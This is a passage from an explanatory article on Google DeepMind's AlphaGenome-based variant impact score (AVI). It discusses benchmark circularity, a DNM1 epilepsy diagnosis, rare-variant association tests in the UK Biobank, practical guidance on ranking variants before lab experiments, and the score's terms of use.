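A benchmark of this kind usually takes patients whose causal variant is known, ranks the candidate variants in each patient's genome, and counts how often the causal variant comes near the top, for example among the first 50. This is closer than a ClinVar test to how a laboratory would use the score, because the causal variant is ranked against the other candidates in the same person's genome.

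A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates are in each list. A random ordering would place the causal variant in the top 50 in 10% of cases with 500 candidates, but in only 1% of cases with 5,000.

The choice of methods for comparison matters too, because many diagnostic programs combine variant scores with a patient's symptoms. If AVI was compared with CADD or GPN-Star used alone, outperforming them would show that it is a better score to include in such a program, but not that it outperforms the programs laboratories already use.

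### The circularity objection

A test is circular if the score and the labels depend on the same information. AVI was trained on allele frequencies, and laboratories often call a variant benign because it is too common to cause a rare disease. AVI might therefore do well on ClinVar partly by distinguishing the kinds of variants that become common, whether or not it can identify harmful ones.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose an extreme test set has 1,000 pathogenic variants, all rare, and 10,000 benign ones, of which 8,000 are common and 2,000 rare. A score that ranks every common variant last and orders the rest at random would have a precision of about 1,000 in 3,000 until all the pathogenic variants had been found, so its AUPRC would be about 0.33. That is nearly four times the 0.09 expected from random ranking, even though the score doesn't separate harmful rare variants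 from harmless ones. Without the common variants in the test, random ranking would also have an AUPRC of about 0.33, and the score would do no better.

AVI cannot behave like this because allele frequency is not one of its inputs. It can reflect frequency only through other inputs that correlate with it, and matching the training variants by type of change and neighbouring letters removes some of that correlation. Cheng and colleagues also kept clinical verdicts out of the training labels. Switzerland Omics notes that some circularity can remain even if developers remove variants that appear in both the training and test sets. Such shared variants are probably a minor problem for AVI because the model is too small to memorize many individual answers.

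The results also count against frequency as the main explanation. Laboratories can call a common variant benign in any part of a gene, so an advantage from frequency should also appear in the 5′ UTR, but AVI has no lead there. Its large leads are in the classes where AlphaGenome predicts the relevant mechanism. This evidence is not conclusive, because laboratories may rely on frequency more in some classes than in others. A better check would compare pathogenic variants only with equally rare benign variants. Agentpedia and Switzerland Omics do not mention such a test.

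A less obvious kind of circularity may matter more for intronic and synonymous variants. American clinical guidelines from 2015 let laboratories count computer predictions of no splicing effect, combined with poor conservation at the position, as weak evidence that a synonymous variant is benign. Laboratories apply similar reasoning to variants deep inside introns. AVI also uses predicted splicing and conservation, so it will tend to agree with classifications based on them even when those classifications are wrong.

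The same problem raises the AUPRC of the competing scores, because GPN-Star is trained on evolutionary data and CADD v1.7's inputs include conservation measures and SpliceAI's predictions. Since several scores benefit at once, the absolute values are less trustworthy than AVI's lead. CADD reached an AUPRC of only 0.35 on synonymous variants despite using SpliceAI's predictions, so including a splicing prediction is evidently not enough. The prediction must also be weighted correctly, and AVI can change its weights from variant to variant.

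*AnnotateMissense* (2026) shows how much the design of a ClinVar test can affect the result. Its developers trained a model on 132,714 missense variants with ClinVar labels. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. In cross-validation, where a model is repeatedly trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest, the MCC was 0.94. In a temporal test, which separates training and test variants by date, it fell to 0.76. If both classes were the same size and the errors were evenly split, the share of variants classified correctly would fall from 97% to 88%.

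AVI should be less exposed to this problem, because *AnnotateMissense*'s model was trained on ClinVar's labels and AVI was not. Part of the fall may also have another cause, such as newer variants being harder to classify. A temporal test would still suit AVI well. Anyone could save today's scores, wait for laboratories to classify variants that are now uncertain, and then check how AVI had ranked them. The laboratories would have to classify the variants without consulting AVI.

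### Tests that escape the objection

Genome-editing screens avoid most of the circularity because they measure whether cells divide, which does not depend on how common a variant is in people or how a laboratory has classified it. ClinVar is not fully independent of the screens, since laboratories use published screens as evidence when they classify variants. This is harmless for AVI's results on the screens, because ClinVar does not influence the measurements.

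The objection also does not apply to the *DNM1* screen, which measured splicing directly, although in only one gene. Nor does it apply to the UK Biobank analysis, which used only variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Nearly all of these would fall in AVI's "proxy impactful" class, so being able to tell common variants from rare ones could not have helped AVI much.

Rare-disease benchmarks probably avoid only some of these biases. Laboratories usually remove common variants before ranking the rest, which would remove any advantage from frequency. But the benchmarks can include only patients whose genetic cause is already known, and many of those causes were found because older programs flagged them. This would favour the older programs and make any advantage of AVI look smaller than it is. The benchmarks would also leave out patients whose causal variants every program ranks low.

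*IsoAlign* describes another useful data set, from the Multiplexed Functional Assay of Splicing using Sort-seq (MFASS). Researchers put thousands of variants into minigenes, short artificial genes that cells splice like natural ones, and measured their effects by sorting and sequencing the cells. A variant counts as positive if it causes a strong loss of normal splicing. Running AVI, SpliceAI and CADD on MFASS would test the splicing part of the AVI score across many genes, with labels that don't depend on clinical judgement or population frequency.

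### What AlphaGenome adds beyond conservation

An ablation study would show how much each input matters. For example, comparing the full AVI model with one retrained without the ten AlphaGenome features, on the same tests, would show how much those features contribute. Agentpedia and Switzerland Omics report no ablation.

The ClinVar results give some indirect evidence of how much AlphaGenome contributes to AVI. For nearly all intronic, synonymous and 3′ UTR SNVs, only the AlphaGenome features and the two conservation measures distinguish one variant from another. GPN-Star is a stronger conservation model than those two measures in at least one respect, because it scores each possible letter separately. AVI still beat the best GPN-Star model by 0.32 in both introns and the 3′ UTR. Conservation alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large, so AlphaGenome probably contributes a good deal in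 these classes.

This reasoning does not apply to protein-altering variants, where AlphaMissense and the flags are active and the lead is only 0.04. AVI might score almost as well on these variants without AlphaGenome.

It also can't separate AlphaGenome's splicing predictions from its other nine features. A useful ablation would replace AlphaGenome's splicing feature with SpliceAI's score, remove the other nine, and retrain the model. If the new model still scored about 0.76 on introns, most of AVI's advantage there would come from combining a good splicing predictor with conservation, which other groups could do without AlphaGenome. If it scored much lower, the chromatin and gene expression features would be contributing substantially to AVI's performance. For someone studying enhancers, this is the most important missing experiment, because splicing predictions don't help there.

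### Tests by outside groups

Outside groups do not appear to have published a benchmark of AVI in the three months after its release. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* used the Atlas to check its own system against "an independent computational model", but it looked up only rs6983267. One variant is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the ARGUS developers chose one already linked to cancer. The check included no harmless variants, so it doesn't show how often AVI gives similar scores to variants that have no effect.

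Later work from DeepMind suggests that AVI has most room to improve on variants that change gene expression in particular kinds of cells. Gayoso and colleagues tested AlphaGenome 2 on such variants, and it beat a version of the first AlphaGenome that they had trained further on the relevant data. It doubled recall at 90% precision, which means it found twice as many true cases when nine out of ten of each model's picks were correct. The study didn't test AVI, but AVI's regulatory features come from the first AlphaGenome, so it probably misses many variants of this kind. Those misses would barely affect its results on the ClinVar classes and genome-editing screens.

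## What early users found in rare disease and in the UK Biobank

Researchers tried the AVI score on two problems before its release. At the Broad Institute, Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria used it to look for the cause of one patient's epilepsy. At the University of Exeter, Gareth Hawkes used it to look for rare variants that affect the amounts of proteins in people's blood. All three co-authored the paper by Cheng and colleagues, so these are not independent tests. Papers that introduce a tool are also more likely to include successful attempts than failed ones.

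### An unsolved case of epilepsy

Covill and O'Donnell-Luria worked with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies rare genetic disorders that earlier tests did not explain. Kahn reports that they used AVI to re-examine several unsolved cases. One patient had an epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that usually begins early in life and impairs development.

Covill explains the method in a statement quoted in a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病* (2026). The team first ranked millions of variants by their precomputed AVI scores, then looked up individual variants' predicted effects in the Atlas. They did not have to choose a gene or a tissue in advance. The search led to chr9:128225994:G>A, a variant in the gene *DNM1* that earlier research on the patient had missed.

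*DNM1* was already a strong candidate for causing this kind of epilepsy. It encodes a protein that nerve cells need to pass signals to one another. Many copies of the protein work together in a chain, so faulty ones can disrupt the chain even when one of the patient's two copies of the gene is healthy.

The news reports and Google DeepMind's announcement do not give the variant's AVI value, its rank in the patient's list or the other filters the team used, so it is hard to judge how much AVI contributed to the search. The team could hardly have missed a variant ranked fifth, but would have picked out one ranked 500th only by noticing that the gene fitted the symptoms.

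### How one letter adds 13 amino acids

The variant lies in an intron, 41 letters before its end. The AG at the end of an intron helps the cell find the place to cut. The variant changes the first of two neighboring Gs to an A, which creates a false AG. If the cell cuts there, the last 39 letters of the intron stay in the finished RNA. Since 39 is a multiple of three, the cell still reads the later triplets correctly, but the protein gains 13 amino acids.

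Geneticists already knew of two variants that have the same effect in this intron. Harms (2022), in *Variant #0000908423*, recorded one, a new mutation five letters away. The other has appeared in several unrelated patients.

| Variant's distance from the end of the intron | Letters left in the RNA | Extra amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| 46 letters (Harms) | 45 | 15 |
| 41 letters (the GREGoR patient) | 39 | 13 |
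| 8 letters (several patients) | 6 | 2 |

These earlier cases make the diagnosis more convincing, but they also make AVI's success less surprising, because a geneticist who knew of them would have had good reason to suspect the new variant. However, a filter that keeps only high-impact labels would have discarded the variant before the geneticist saw it, because the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor gives its splicing labels only to variants much closer to the end of an intron. Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity*, describe a similar problem in inherited retinal diseases, where variants deep inside introns account for a substantial share of the cases that remain unsolved after sequencing focused on exons.

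*DNM1* has two alternative versions of one exon, and the brain mainly uses the one just after this intron. Kahn reports that blood cells barely produce this part of the RNA, so earlier RNA sequencing of the patient's blood had been inconclusive. AlphaGenome could predict what would happen in brain tissue without a brain sample.

Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score, according to Kahn, so the team could use AlphaGenome's splicing predictions for the tissue and the splice site. Laboratory experiments then confirmed the change in splicing, and the variant was reclassified as "likely pathogenic", a term American clinical guidelines use for more than 90% certainty.

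Cheng and colleagues also ranked the variants of GREGoR patients whose cases researchers had already solved, which gives a better idea of how often the method works than a single case does. Kahn reports that AVI put the known cause among the top 50 candidates in 29.5% of these cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD. In every 100 such patients, AVI would therefore place about 17 more causes in the top 50 than CADD would, but a team that stopped there would still miss about 70.

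### The laboratory screen of *DNM1*

The team also used five cell lines to test 796 variants at 265 positions in *DNM1*, essentially every possible SNV in that stretch. For each variant, they measured how often the cells used alternative splice sites. Google DeepMind says the screen confirmed the prediction for the patient's variant and found others nearby with similar effects. If one of those appears in a future patient, a geneticist will already have a measurement of its effect.

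Switzerland Omics reports how well four scores identified the variants that altered splicing:

| Score | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome's merged splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI's splicing attribution | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

The 0.003 gap between AlphaGenome and SpliceAI is too small to matter. A change in one variant's rank could account for it, and measurement noise could reverse the order if the team repeated the experiment.

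All four scores may also look better here than they would elsewhere. The researchers chose this stretch of DNA because AlphaGenome had predicted a striking effect there and a patient's illness fitted the prediction. A fairer test would use stretches chosen without looking at any model's predictions.

### What AVI contributed to the diagnosis

The screen tested AVI's splicing attribution, not the AVI score. The attribution did exactly as well as the AlphaGenome score it is based on. A laboratory that already runs SpliceAI on every variant would probably have been warned about the *DNM1* variant too.

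AVI scored splicing changes on the same scale as other kinds of harm. SpliceAI alone can't show whether a probable splicing change in one gene deserves attention before a missense variant in another. AVI let the team work from one list without deciding beforehand to look for splicing errors. How much this helped depends on where other methods would have ranked the variant. The most useful comparison would rank all of this patient's variants with AVI, with CADD, and with SpliceAI and AlphaMissense side by side.

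When researchers already suspect one gene and have a short list of variants, AlphaGenome's individual predictions are sometimes enough, and there is little need to rank the whole genome. In another family, several siblings had a neurological disease that pointed to the gene *PLA2G6*, but the diagnosis was incomplete because the disease requires two faulty copies of the gene. Researchers used AlphaGenome to score 91 non-coding variants near *PLA2G6* that the affected siblings shared with their father. The model predicted that one of them would create a false splice site, and RNA from an unrelated carrier of the same variant confirmed the prediction.

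AVI is more useful when researchers have no such lead. Žiga Avsec, who heads genomics at DeepMind, told Randolph and Hall that a single score is a good starting point for those who don't know which cell types or molecular processes a disease involves.

### Why population studies group rare variants

Hawkes investigated which rare non-coding variants affect a measurable trait across a population, using data from the UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers.

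The simplest approach is to test one variant at a time by comparing carriers with everyone else. If m people carry a rare variant and their average protein level differs from other people's by β standard deviations, the strength of the evidence is roughly

z = β × √m.

A larger z means a smaller p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant has no effect. Doubling the effect doubles z, but doubling the number of carriers raises z by only about 41%.

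Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions*, used this approach in an earlier study of UK Biobank proteins. They ran about 128 million tests on single variants. More than six million would have passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, so they required a p-value below 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a z of about 6.3. The rare non-coding variants they found changed protein levels by an average of 1.15 standard deviations. A variant with that effect needs about 30 carriers to pass the stricter threshold, but many variants in whole-genome data appear in only one or two people.

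Researchers therefore pool variants that might have the same effect. In coding DNA, the gene is a natural group because variants that break the same protein should have similar effects. Non-coding DNA has no equally clear unit. A stretch of DNA upstream of a gene may contain hundreds of rare variants, most of which probably do nothing.

Harmless variants weaken the result because their carriers have ordinary protein levels, which pulls the group's average towards normal. Suppose 40 people carry variants that lower a protein's level by one standard deviation. The table shows the effect of adding carriers of harmless variants to the group.

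| Carriers of working variants | Carriers of harmless variants | Average difference | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −1.00 | 6.3 | 0.00000000025 |
| 40 | 120 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 360 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The 40 informative people are in the group each time, but in the last row their effect is barely distinguishable from chance. (The z and p columns ignore the sign of the difference.)

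A good filter restores the signal by removing harmless variants. An overly strict one also removes variants that have an effect. If it left only 20 of the 40 informative carriers and nobody else, z would be 4.5 instead of 6.3, still much higher than the unfiltered group's 2.0. A filter can therefore be useful even if it misses half of the variants that matter.

### Burden tests, SKAT and ACAT

Hawkes used three established methods to test whether a chosen group of variants is associated with the trait. Each method suits different situations.

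A burden test counts how many rare variants from a chosen group each person carries and checks whether people with higher counts have higher or lower protein levels. It works best when most of the variants have an effect and the effects go in the same direction. If half of the carriers have a variant that raises the protein level and the other half have one that lowers it by the same amount, the effects cancel out and the test detects no association.

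SKAT, the sequence kernel association test, avoids this cancellation. It first calculates a number Sⱼ for each variant, which is positive if carriers tend to have more of the protein and negative if they tend to have less. It then squares these numbers before adding them up:

Q = Σ wⱼ² Sⱼ².

The weights wⱼ let researchers give some variants more influence than others. Squaring makes every term positive, so variants with opposite effects both strengthen the result. Squaring is especially useful in non-coding DNA. In the 2025 study, 86% of the rare coding variants associated with a protein level lowered it, compared with 65% of the non-coding ones.

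ACAT, the aggregated Cauchy association test, combines p-values. It suits groups in which only a few variants matter. The method converts each p-value into a number that is close to zero for an unremarkable result and enormous for a very small p-value, then takes the average:

T = average of tan[(0.5 − p) × π].

The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T) / π. If a group has 100 variants, one with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ and 99 with p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is 10⁻⁸. This is 100 times larger than the p-value of the one informative variant, but the signal is still detectable.

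One form of ACAT, ACAT-V, combines evidence from the individual variants in a group. Another, ACAT-O, combines the results of the burden test, SKAT and ACAT-V. ACAT-O is a sensible choice when researchers don't know which situation they are in.

### More associations with protein levels

The 2025 study gave little reason to expect filtering to help much. Hawkes and colleagues found 357 non-coding regions in which a group of rare variants was associated with a protein level. In 74 of these regions, no single variant reached the significance threshold, which shows the value of grouping. But the researchers found more than 90% of the regions without filtering for conservation or constraint, the tendency of a region to vary little among people. The JARVIS filter revealed only 16 regions that the other analyses missed. Either filtering was of limited use in non-coding DNA, or the available filters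 were poor.

According to Switzerland Omics, the new analysis covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 people and used only variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Hawkes took conventional groups of non-coding variants, kept only the variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions, and ran the usual burden, SKAT and ACAT tests. With these filters, he found 22% more independent associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels. "Independent" means the association remains after accounting for other nearby signals.

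The result supports using the Atlas as a filter. If its predictions were unrelated to biology, keeping the top 1% would be the same as keeping a random 1%, which would usually destroy a signal instead of strengthening it.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from AVI, because some filters used AVI and others used AlphaGenome's predictions directly. In the paper's abstract, Google DeepMind and its partners credit the extra statistical power to "the combined Atlas resource". Separate totals for the two kinds of filter would show whether AVI's other inputs, such as conservation, added anything beyond AlphaGenome's predictions.

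After a further correction for known effects of single variants, 241 associations remained, and 177 of them (73%) came from groups filtered with the Atlas. The gain of 22% suggests that the older groups could also detect most of these regions, and that the Atlas groups often gave the stronger result. If the older groups had missed all 177, the Atlas would have nearly quadrupled the number of associations, from 64 to 241.

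With Atlas filters, there was also a change in which tests found the associations, with more coming from burden tests and SKAT and fewer from ACAT-V. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the filtered groups contain a higher proportion of functional variants. That is reasonable, since ACAT-V's main advantage is that it can handle many harmless variants.

Predictions have also helped in coding DNA. Jang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of coding variants with protein language models, which learn patterns from large numbers of protein sequences. Their test found about 46% more associations than standard burden tests. This figure is not directly comparable with Hawkes's 22%, because the traits, variants and starting methods differed. Jang and colleagues used the predictions as estimates of effect size, whereas a top-1% filter treats all variants in the top 1% the same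 and ignores those just outside it. Using AVI scores as weights might therefore find associations that a fixed limit misses. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* takes another approach, combining several kinds of annotation in one statistical model.

Filtering variants cannot correct faulty sequencing data. In the 2025 study, proteins with unusually many independent signals often had genes with poor sequencing coverage. When a method misses the variant that affects a protein, several nearby variants can appear to have independent effects. For this and similar reasons, Hawkes and his colleagues excluded all but 1,026 of 2,891 proteins. A variant in a poorly covered region could have a high AVI score and a strong association with the protein without affecting it.

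### Four variants near *PLA2G7*

The clearest example concerns *PLA2G7*, which encodes a protein in the blood that researchers have linked to ageing. Hawkes tested a region upstream of the gene with three sets of variants. Switzerland Omics gives the best result for each:

| Filter | Variants kept | Best test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
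| AVI, top 1% | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The unfiltered result did not pass the study's significance threshold. It may have missed only narrowly, since the threshold for groups in the 2025 study was 8.71 × 10⁻⁹. JARVIS was enough to make the association significant, so AVI was not needed to find it, but AVI left four variants to investigate instead of 33.

The test that gave the strongest result also changed, from ACAT-O with 526 variants, most of them presumably harmless, to a simple burden test with four. People who carried one of the four had protein levels 1.73 standard deviations below average, which would place a typical carrier in the lowest 4% or so of the population.

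A p-value of 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ corresponds to a z of about 7.4. With an effect (β) of 1.73, the formula z = β × √m implies only about 18 carriers (m) among more than 54,000 people. The evidence is strong despite the small number of carriers because the effect is so large. However, each of the four variants may have only a handful of carriers, so one could be harmless without changing the overall result much.

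The comparison with JARVIS is not entirely fair either, because JARVIS kept about 6% of the variants and AVI less than 1%. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from how strict the filters were. Comparing AVI's four variants with JARVIS's top four would separate the effect of strictness from that of accuracy. Still, the two scores use different information. *Prioritizing non-coding regions based on human genomic constraint and sequence context* explains that JARVIS relies on constraint and sequence context.

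Google DeepMind says the analysis let Hawkes "pinpoint specific regulatory variants" that drive protein levels, and gives *EGLN1*, a gene involved in sensing oxygen, as a second example. The evidence for *PLA2G7* does not fully support that claim. The association shows that AVI selected a group of variants whose carriers have less of the protein, but not which of the four variants are responsible or how they act. They might weaken a binding site for a transcription factor or change where RNA copies begin. AVI could also have ranked some of them highly mainly because of conservation. To find out, researchers would need to edit each variant into suitable cells and measure the gene's output, much as the *DNM1* team measured splicing.

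University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions* states that a variant with a higher score is more likely to cause disease. Hawkes's analysis didn't test this, because it compared variants with protein levels, not diagnoses, and a low protein level is not itself a disease.

*DNM1* and *PLA2G7* may also be relatively easy cases for the model. Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. The *DNM1* variant affects splicing, and the *PLA2G7* variants lie upstream of the gene, where promoters are found. Neither example shows how well AVI would find a functional variant in a distant enhancer.

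### Nineteen regions linked to body mass index

Hawkes then used the Atlas to study body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Google DeepMind reports that the analysis started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in the UK Biobank. Hawkes kept the 1% that the Atlas predicts to have the most impact and identified 19 regions associated with BMI. The announcement does not say whether he selected the variants by AVI score or by individual AlphaGenome predictions.

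These regions are harder to interpret than the protein results. When a variant near *PLA2G7* is associated with a low level of the protein that *PLA2G7* encodes, the gene involved is fairly obvious. BMI, by contrast, depends on many genes, as well as on diet and other circumstances. A region associated with BMI could act through any of several nearby genes, in the brain, fat or another tissue. To narrow this down, researchers would have to use AlphaGenome's separate predictions.

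Google DeepMind also does not report how many regions the same analysis finds without the filter, so we can't tell from the 19 regions how much the filter helped. The company does not mention checking the result in a second group of people. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, a study of three body-size traits that used JARVIS as one of its filters, included such a check. Until someone repeats the BMI analysis in another population, some of the 19 regions could be false leads.

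## Using the score before laboratory testing

AVI is meant to be used after sequencing and before experiments. The parts of the Atlas suggest that a researcher could filter the variants, rank the rest by AVI, read the attributions, open the underlying predictions for the relevant tissue, and then choose an experiment that measures the predicted effect. Google DeepMind does not prescribe a fixed procedure.

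### From a genome to a ranked list

The team first has to make sure it is looking up the right variants. Agentpedia notes that the Atlas uses hg38, the current standard version of the reference genome. Many older data sets use hg19, in which the same position number often refers to a different letter. Google DeepMind recommends converting hg19 positions with a program called LiftOver. A mistake is easy to miss because AlphaGenome's prediction function accepts a reference letter that does not match the genome. Comparing every reference letter in the list with hg38 would reveal the problem, since wrong positions match by chance only about a quarter of the time.

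The recorded position of an indel also needs checking. Deleting any one A from AAAA gives the same sequence, so two laboratories can record the same deletion at different positions. Geneticists use the leftmost position by convention. DeepMind's software has a function that moves an indel to that position, but the user has to call it.

AVI doesn't account for allele frequency, so the team can then discard variants too common to cause the disease. They can narrow the list further by inheritance. If a child is ill and both parents are healthy, the team might keep new mutations, along with suspicious variants in any gene where the child inherited one from each parent.

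Filtering by gene is riskier. Keeping only genes that fit the symptoms works well for coding variants, but an enhancer may control a distant gene rather than the nearest one, so a strict filter could remove an enhancer variant before AVI has ranked it. Using knowledge of genes to reorder the list after ranking is safer, with coding and non-coding variants in separate lists.

### Two variants with the same score

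Suppose a child has an unexplained heart muscle disease, and five variants remain that rank near the top of the team's lists or lie in genes that fit the symptoms. The values below are invented, and the AVI scores are PHRED-scaled.

| Variant | AVI | Largest attribution | AlphaGenome's prediction for heart tissue | First experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deep inside an intron | 24 | Splicing | A false splice site adds 70 letters to the RNA | Measure splicing |
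| B, in a promoter | 24 | Transcription-factor binding | One factor binds half as much, and the gene yields 30% less RNA | Measure the gene's output |
| C, missense | 22 | AlphaMissense | Almost no change in RNA | Test the protein |
| D, far from any gene | 21 | Conservation | No clear change | None yet |
| E, in an enhancer 200,000 letters from its gene | 8 | Accessibility | The enhancer is 10% less accessible | Depends on other evidence |

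Variants A and B have the same score, but an experiment suited to one could miss the effect of the other. For A, the team could build a minigene that contains the intron and the exons on either side, put versions with and without the variant into cells, and measure how much of the RNA contains the extra 70 letters. Since 70 is not a multiple of three, the cell would misread the triplets after the extra piece in any RNA that contains it. The proportion matters because a false splice site that the cell uses 5% of the time may do no harm. RNA from the patient's heart would be better evidence than a minigene, but few patients have a heart tissue sample available, and blood cells may not use the gene.

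A splicing test on variant B would probably find nothing. The team could instead attach both versions of the promoter to a reporter gene, which is quick, or edit the variant into heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, which is slower but leaves the gene in its natural place. The size of the predicted effect determines how many measurements are needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replicates per version is roughly

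n = 16 × (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between replicates and δ is the difference to be detected. If σ is 25% of the gene's normal output, a 30% fall needs about 11 replicates of each version. A 10% fall would need 100.

The team might also want to know which transcription factor is affected by B. The Atlas includes more than 2,500 motifs, short DNA sequences that recur across the genome, many of which are binding sites. Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert at the Stowers Institute for Medical Research used these motifs to separate factors that only change how accessible the DNA is from those that also switch genes on or off. They also identified repressors that block a gene while leaving its DNA accessible, as SiliconANGLE reports. If B weakened the binding site of such a repressor, an accessibility test would show no change even though the gene's output rose. Measuring the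 gene's RNA is therefore safer than testing accessibility when the factor is unknown.

It helps to choose the tissue before looking at the predictions. AlphaGenome covers hundreds of tissues and cell types, and a researcher who searches them all for a large change will usually find one. A strong effect predicted only in skin gives little reason to run an experiment on a heart disease.

A positive result would show that the variant changes splicing or expression in the cells tested. To link the variant to the disease, the team would still need evidence from people, such as relatives who have both the variant and the illness or unrelated patients with similar variants and symptoms.

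### When a low score ends the search too soon

A team that tested only variants with an AVI of 20 or more would exclude variant E. But E's low score is weak evidence that the variant has no effect, because AlphaGenome can miss variants in enhancers, as Avsec warned.

How much a low score counts against a variant depends on the suspected mechanism, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the gene and the family history give E a 20% chance of being the cause, or odds of 0.25. About 90% of harmless variants score below 10. If 45% of harmful variants in distant enhancers also score below 10, the low score multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.90, or one half, and the chance falls to about 11%. E would still deserve attention. If E were instead suspected of disrupting splicing, which AlphaGenome predicts well, perhaps only 5% of harmful variants would score below 10. The chance would then fall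 to about 1.4%, and the team could reasonably move on.

Other evidence can justify reconsidering a low-scoring variant. If RNA from the patient shows that one copy of a gene is almost silent and no coding variant explains it, the team should examine non-coding variants around the gene whatever their scores. The same applies in a recessive disease when the patient has one clearly harmful variant in a gene that fits the symptoms but the team hasn't found the second. In both cases, how a variant ranks against others near that gene matters much more than its genome-wide rank.

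### Where to set the cut-off

Google DeepMind recommends no AVI cut-off in its announcement or its FAQ. The closest example is the UK Biobank work, where Gareth Hawkes kept the top 1% of non-coding variants. That cut-off may not match an AVI of 20, which marks the top 1% of all SNVs. Hawkes was also testing groups of variants, so his analysis could tolerate losing some that mattered. When a single variant explains a patient's illness, filtering it out means missing the cause.

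The table shows the trade-off for an invented patient with 300 candidate variants, one of which is the cause.

| AVI cut-off | Chance that the cause is on the list | Harmless variants on the list | Average tests per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 50% | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 80% | 60 | 76 |

The averages make the lowest cut-off look better than it is. Lowering the cut-off from 20 to 10 adds about 52 tests and raises the chance of a diagnosis by 30 percentage points, so each additional diagnosis requires about 174 more tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a test and what else the laboratory could do with the money.

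Which variants are worth testing depends on the kind of experiment. If each variant needs its own line of edited stem cells, a laboratory may manage only five. A multiplexed assay can measure hundreds of variants together, as the *DNM1* screen did, so including the low-scoring ones in the same stretch of DNA costs little. The same fixed cut-off makes little sense for both. For expensive tests, it is more practical to work down from the highest score and stop when the next variant is no longer likely enough to have an effect to justify its cost.

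Testing a few variants from below the cut-off also helps, because otherwise the laboratory can't estimate how many variants with an effect it is missing. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 20 randomly chosen low-scoring variants show no effect, the true share with an effect could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Ways to look up scores

The web portal suits researchers with a handful of variants. It needs no programming, and they can move from a variant's AVI score to its attributions and the predictions behind them. For longer lists, a program can request the data through the AlphaGenome API.

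Anyone who wants to score whole genomes can download the tables of AVI scores and attributions. Switzerland Omics also lists a 20.6-gigabyte file of merged splicing scores. The AVI table is enough for ranking, and all three files fit on an ordinary external drive. A team with local files can look up a patient's variants without sending them to an outside service.

The SNV tables do not cover indels. According to Agentpedia, the Atlas takes its indels from gnomAD, the UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us, so a patient's new indel may be missing. The team can still run AlphaGenome on it to predict its molecular effects.

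DeepMind also offers the Atlas as a "skill" in Google Antigravity, a platform for AI agents that write and run code. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent can load for a particular task. A researcher could ask an agent to look up 200 variants, sort them and collect the splicing predictions for the top 20. Mistakes are harder to notice when an agent does these steps, so it helps to have it record the genome version, the model version and whether each AVI value is raw or PHRED-scaled.

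### What the terms allow

The scores are free for non-commercial research. According to Google DeepMind's FAQ, the terms prohibit using Atlas scores or the API's direct outputs to make clinical decisions or train machine learning models.

In a search like the one for the heart patient, a research team can use AVI to decide which variant to test, but under the clinical rule a doctor may not choose a treatment because of the score. The experiments and the evidence from the family have to support the diagnosis without the score.

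The ban on training affects developers of genetic software. Many diagnostic programs learn from solved cases how to combine variant scores with symptoms. As the FAQ words the rule, developers could not train such a program with AVI as an input. New scores often come into wider use as inputs to other trained models, as SpliceAI's predictions did in CADD v1.7, and the ban would prevent this for AVI.

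Companies have only partial access. When the Atlas came out in September, DeepMind promised commercial use through Google Cloud "soon". By late November, the FAQ listed Google Cloud as the way for companies to use AlphaGenome, but did not explicitly include the Atlas or its AVI scores. A drug company could therefore pay to run the model on its own variants, but should ask Google before relying on the precomputed ranking. AlphaGenome 2 is at an earlier stage. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), non-commercial researchers can use it through the API, while commercial research is in a small preview.

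### What AlphaGenome 2 changes

The first AlphaGenome predicts a fixed set of tracks for every tissue and cell type at once. AlphaGenome 2 also takes a "condition", which specifies the tissue, cell type or cell state to predict. The model represents the condition as a list of numbers that adjusts its calculations from the earliest layers, so it can process the same DNA differently for a heart muscle cell and an immune cell instead of distinguishing them only at the end. Gayoso and colleagues trained AlphaGenome 2 on bulk data and on 3,977 additional tracks from single-cell experiments in humans and mice.

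A researcher can choose a condition from Google DeepMind's list or supply their own RNA measurements from up to 256 cells. The model can work out a condition from the gene activity these measurements show, without retraining. This could help with a rare cell type or with cells from diseased tissue, but DeepMind warns that the model may fail if the cells differ greatly from those in the training data. Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, notes that DeepMind has not released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. A team studying patients' cells would therefore have to send the cell data to Google's service, which the patients' consent forms may not allow.

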